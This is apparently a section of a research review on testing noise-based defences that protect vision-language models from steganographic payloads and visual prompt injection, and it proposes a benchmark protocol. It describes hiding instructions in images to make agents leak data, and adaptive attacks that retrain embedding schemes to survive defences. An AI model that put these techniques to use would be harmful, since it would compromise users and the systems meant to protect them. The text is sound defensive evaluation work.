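No known benchmark tests whether a noise-based defence protects a VLM against payloads from unseen embedding schemes. Steganalysis benchmarks include payloads but don't test a VLM, and VLM benchmarks cover attacks or image noise without payloads. A defender can build a suitable test by combining methods from both kinds of benchmark. The test needs several hundred images, comparisons with harmless images and an attacker who knows the defence.

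### Benchmarks with payloads

ALASKA#2, the photograph collection that supplied many of SADBench's cover images, is also an established steganalysis benchmark. Sun and colleagues compare it with three older benchmarks and find that all four hide random bits. Random bits are enough to measure how well a detector recognises an embedding scheme, but they contain no instruction for a model to follow. SADBench instead hides harmful instructions and pictures, and it tests detectors on unseen schemes. However, it does not give the stego images to a VLM or let the attacker adapt to the detector.

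Shukri and colleagues ran vision models on stego images, and they point out that detecting a payload does not show whether it would change a model's output. They used the models only to classify images and did not test a noise-based defence.

Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) tested the decoding route in *Agentic AI Defense*. They hid instructions in the logo of an email signature, using LSB, DCT or the file's metadata, and gave an AI agent a tool that decodes such images. Without a defence, all the attacks leaked data. Two filters that searched the decoded text for suspicious wording each let 62.5% of the attacks through. The researchers' own defence stopped every attack by marking everything a decoding tool returns as untrusted and blocking sensitive actions that depend on it. It should work equally well for unseen schemes, provided the system can identify which of its tools decode hidden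 content. The study did not test whether noise would have destroyed the payloads.

### Benchmarks with a VLM

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measured how 49 kinds of image distortion, most of them at three strengths, affect 11 open VLMs. The benchmark includes no attacks, so it can measure only how much a defence lowers accuracy on clean images. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, the worst distortion lowered each model's accuracy by 26 to 34 percentage points. Resampling and warping caused the largest losses, while strong noise and compression often had little effect. How severe a distortion looked was a poor predictor of the loss. Mild glass blur, which displaces pixels locally, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, but strong darkening lowered it by only 1.6. A defence that resizes or warps images may therefore do more harm than one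 that adds visible noise.

Benchmarks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules, do include attackers. The broadest, *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 attacks, 15 defences and 18 models. None of the five earlier benchmarks in its comparison has more than six attacks or four defences. Some of its attacks are computed perturbations, and one defence, UniGuard, purifies the input, but the published results don't include a test of UniGuard against those perturbations. The researchers ran the perturbations on an undefended MiniGPT-4 and tested the defences against four other attacks.

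*SmoothGuard* (2025) tests a noise-based defence on VLMs using the prompts of the jailbreak benchmark MM-SafetyBench, but replaces all the benchmark's pictures with a single adversarial image computed in advance. The test therefore covers many harmful requests but only one hidden modification.

Benchmarks for web agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf, test defences against the most determined attackers. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdaptiveVPI, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and can use the defence's feedback to revise a deceptive pop-up as many as ten times. The attacks achieved their final goal in about 92% of cases, averaged over the defences. The benchmark excludes changes to individual pixels, so it does not cover hidden payloads or perturbations.

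SISS-Bench, introduced in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), is the closest match to a complete test. Its pictures contain text that a VLM does not report at 512 × 512 pixels but can read once the picture has shrunk to 64 × 64. Resizing therefore exposes this payload, although it destroys most others. Across four commercial models, the average ASR was 58.8% at 64 × 64 pixels but only 5.6% at 336 × 336, the input size of LLaVA-1.5, so the danger is mostly limited to systems that shrink images drastically.

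In a separate test on 100 images, resampling, median filtering, JPEG compression, blurring and random masking left the ASR between 67% and 69%, compared with 68% without a defence. Zhao and colleagues also tested ScaleGuard, which rejects an image if text appears consistently in its shrunken versions but not in the large one. It reduced the ASR from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 images.

### The missing combination

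The table shows what each benchmark or study includes.

| Benchmark or study | Payload from an embedding scheme | VLM | Noise-based defence | Attacker who adapts to the defence | Unseen schemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALASKA#2 | random bits | no | no | no | some transfer tests |
| SADBench | text and pictures | no | no | only to compression | yes |
| Shukri and colleagues | yes | no, classifiers | no | no | no |
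| Yocam and colleagues | yes | agent with a decoding tool | no | varies the wording | no |
| Pathade | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| VLM-RobustBench | no | yes | noise without an attack | no | no |
| OmniSafeBench-MM | no | yes | purification | no | no |
| SmoothShift | no | yes | smoothing and movement, no added noise | yes | no |
| AdaptiveVPI | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| SISS-Bench | no, blended text | yes | filters and masking | one round | no |

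Only Pathade's experiment combines payloads, a VLM and added noise, and its results have the faults described earlier. None of the work in the table tests a VLM with payloads from unseen schemes, or tests a noise-based defence for a VLM against an attacker who redesigns the embedding scheme to survive it. The protocol below would fill these gaps.

### Fix the route and the attacker's knowledge

The tester first has to decide how the payload is supposed to affect the model. A test of the decoding route needs a program that can read the steganographic scheme, and the defence must process the file before that program opens it. A test of the steering route must exclude any such program, because otherwise a successful attack could have used either route. A test of the trigger route needs a model that someone has tampered with.

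A report of the test must also state what the attacker knows about both the model and the defence. Jain and colleagues surveyed 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities and found that 36 assumed no access to the model's internals, 16 assumed full access, 4 assumed partial access and 9 assumed a mixture. These categories do not cover what the attacker knows about the defence.

### Measure the attack without a defence

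An undefended ASR needs several comparisons. The same questions should accompany four versions of each image:

1. the unmodified image
2. a stego image with random bits
3. a stego image with the instruction, hidden by the same scheme and at the same length
4. an image with the instruction written in plain letters

Comparing the second and third versions shows whether the payload's content matters. The fourth shows whether the model would obey the instruction at all. The unmodified image is needed as a baseline because *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports substantial instability after harmless changes such as padding an image or shifting it by a few pixels.

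*Hiding in Plain Floats* (2026) illustrates the value of such controls, although its payloads are not in images. With a text classifier as the defence, the full attack succeeded in 94.3% of attempts, while the same instruction in plain text never succeeded. Other controls showed that neither hiding the instruction nor splitting it into fragments was enough on its own. The study ran 14,400 trials with an attack and 4,800 without one.

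The definition of success can change the result more than the defence does. When Zhao and colleagues replaced their lenient judge with one that required an exact match, the undefended attack success rate on the same 70 images fell from 61.4% to 15.7%. A model can also read an instruction without acting on it. In their web-agent test, Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in 67.7% of cases but took a harmful action in only 4.0%, compared with 37.3% and 2.3% for the baseline. If all 300 cases counted, there were 12 harmful actions against the baseline's 7, a difference that chance could easily produce.

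### Use enough images

In Pathade's experiment, the average ASR was 24.3%, and a preprocessing layer stopped 23.7% of attacks, which leaves an ASR of about 18.5%. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and each is measured on a separate group of images, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

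= 7.84 × 0.3347 / 0.00336 ≈ 780

With 500 images per group, the chance of detecting the difference falls to about 61%, and with 100 it is only 17%.

Testing the same images with and without the defence requires fewer images than testing a different set in each condition. The McNemar test suits this design and counts only images whose outcome changes. If the defence stops attacks on 5.8% of the images and never makes a failed attack succeed, about 130 images are enough. If it stops attacks on 10% but makes failed attacks succeed on 4.2%, the net reduction is the same but the test needs about 330 images. JPEG compression had both effects in the SISS-Bench test, stopping three attacks and making four others succeed.

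A test cannot establish that a defence works if the outcome changes on only a few images. Under the stricter judge, ScaleGuard reduced an adaptive attack's successes from seven to three among 40 images. All four changes favoured the defence, but if the defence had no effect, four changes would still all go the same way 12.5% of the time. Getting that probability below 5% takes at least six changes, all in the same direction.

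### Vary the strength of the defence

The researcher should then run the defence at several strengths, for example with noise of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 pixel levels, and plot the ASR against clean performance. One defence is clearly better than another only if it has a lower ASR at the same clean performance. SmoothShift and AOM are easy to compare because their clean averages were almost equal in the tests by Chen and colleagues, but comparing defences with different clean scores requires the whole curve.

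The strength of the noise depends on its unit and on the stage at which the defence adds it. A standard deviation of 0.1 means about 26 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, about 7 levels if the defence adds the noise after CLIP's normalisation, and a tenth of a level if values run from 0 to 255. Noise of a tenth of a level would have almost no effect after rounding.

Clean performance also needs a reference point. Saxena and colleagues ask the same questions without the image and express the damage as a share of the benefit the image provided:

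share lost = (clean accuracy − accuracy after processing) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without an image)

On MMMU-Pro, a set of specialist exam questions, a small Qwen3-VL model scored 31.5% with the image and 24.4% without. The worst distortion lowered its score by 7.4 points, more than the 7.1 points it gained from seeing the image. On MMBench the same model lost more points, 26.3, but this was only 55% of its gain from seeing the image.

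Average accuracy can hide other damage. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found that mild distortion sometimes raises accuracy because wrong answers happen to become right, even as the model's confidence becomes less reliable. A test should therefore count both the answers that become right and those that become wrong. It should also plot a separate curve for questions about text, because in the SmoothShift experiments stronger smoothing noticeably lowered accuracy on these questions while the clean caption score stayed fairly stable.

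The researcher must choose the final noise strength on different images from those used for the test. Zhao and colleagues separated their images this way for ScaleGuard, setting its thresholds on 30 attacked and 30 clean images and leaving them unchanged for the test. However, the tuning and test images appear to share the same ten hidden instructions, so the test does not measure how well ScaleGuard handles new ones.

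### Leave out one family of schemes at a time

To test protection against unseen schemes, the researcher divides the schemes into families, such as LSB, frequency, encoder–decoder, invertible and diffusion-based methods. The researcher then tunes the defence on all but one family, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this for each family. Leaving out a single scheme is not enough, because a similar scheme used in tuning may leave similar traces. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a related benchmark, OODRobustBench, which changes both the data and the type of attack. A test of hidden payloads should likewise use new photographs and instructions.

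The main result should be the highest attack success rate (ASR) among the held-out families, since an attacker can choose the scheme. Jia and colleagues' jailbreak results on GPT-4o show how misleading an average can be.

| Defence | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 23.0% | 9.7% | 56.6% | 12.9% | 25.5% | 56.6% |
| UniGuard | 3.5% | 6.3% | 49.5% | 3.9% | 15.8% | 49.5% |
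| QGuard | 18.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.6% | 18.7% |

UniGuard lowers the average by more than a third, but MML attacks still succeed about half the time. QGuard stops MML almost completely but does little against CS-DJ.

The highest of several measured ASRs tends to be slightly too high, because chance partly determines which family looks worst. If five families each have a true ASR of 10% and are each tested on 330 images, the highest measured rate will be about 12% on average. Retesting the worst family on new images corrects this.

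With five families, eight strengths and 330 images, such a test requires 13,200 model runs, which take only about 12 hours at 3.3 seconds per answer. Adding the random-bit control doubles the time. Training the schemes may take longer than testing the defence.

### Attack the defence itself

A defence that stops nearly all fixed attacks can still fail against an attack adapted to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that add protective instructions to a language model's prompt. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an attack that searched for weaknesses in the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. Noise-based defences work differently, so these figures do not apply to them, but they also need to be tested against attacks that search for their weaknesses.

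For a perturbation, an adaptive attack uses BPDA to account for the defence's processing and EOT to account for its randomness. For a payload, the attacker retrains the embedding scheme with the defence between the hiding and recovery steps. If the payload is meant to steer the VLM, the retraining should reward changes in the VLM's answer rather than accurate recovery of the bits.

Three checks can reveal an attack that is too weak. Its success rate should not fall when it is given more computation or a larger perturbation budget, and an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, should do at least as well as an oblivious one. The ScaleGuard test fails the last check: 15.0% of adaptive attacks got past the defence, compared with 24.3% of oblivious ones. The two groups of images differed, but more likely, one brief round of retraining weakened the attack. Even without a defence,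 the adaptive attack succeeded only 42.5% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the oblivious one.

A random defence should draw new random values for every run, and the attacker should not know them. Saxena and colleagues fix the random seed for each image so that others can reproduce their results exactly, which is sensible when there is no attacker. In a security test, a fixed seed may let the attacker prepare for one noise pattern, or it may hide how often a second attempt would succeed. Researchers should repeat each attack with several seeds and report both the average ASR and the share of images on which at least one attempt succeeds.

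### Report the time and the false alarms

Tests should report the defence's time per image in seconds, not only as a ratio, counting every step and stating the hardware and image size. ScaleGuard examines ten versions of each image, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how long this takes. The attacker's effort also matters. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, a survey by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), lists the number of queries and the time required among the standard measures.

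If the defence relies on a detector, the test must also account for how rare stego images are. Suppose a detector catches 99% of them, wrongly flags 1% of clean images, and one image in 10,000 carries a payload. Among a million images:

- 100 carry a payload, and the detector flags 99 of them
- 999,900 are clean, and the detector flags 9,999 of them

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and stego images, the same detector would have an F1 score of 0.99.

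For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 clean images with no false alarms. SADBench's larger test set has about 1,440 clean images. ScaleGuard flagged none of the 70 clean images in its main test, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4%. False alarms matter less if the system merely purifies the images it flags.

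### Signs of a weak test

| Error | Sign | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Only bit recovery measured | bit errors or payload PSNR, but no model answers | a damaged payload may still steer the vision encoder |
| No model in the loop | only detection scores or image quality | a detected payload may be harmless, and a missed one may not be |
| No harmless comparison | an ASR without a rate for unmodified images | ordinary variation in answers can count as success |
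| Fixed random seeds | one run per image and no spread between runs | the attacker may benefit from trying again |
| Noise units not stated | a value for σ without the pixel range or processing stage | the same number can mean invisible or destructive noise |
| Scores averaged over schemes | one ASR for several schemes | the attacker can choose the scheme that works best |
| Weak adaptive attack | a lower ASR than the oblivious attack | the defence looks stronger than it is |
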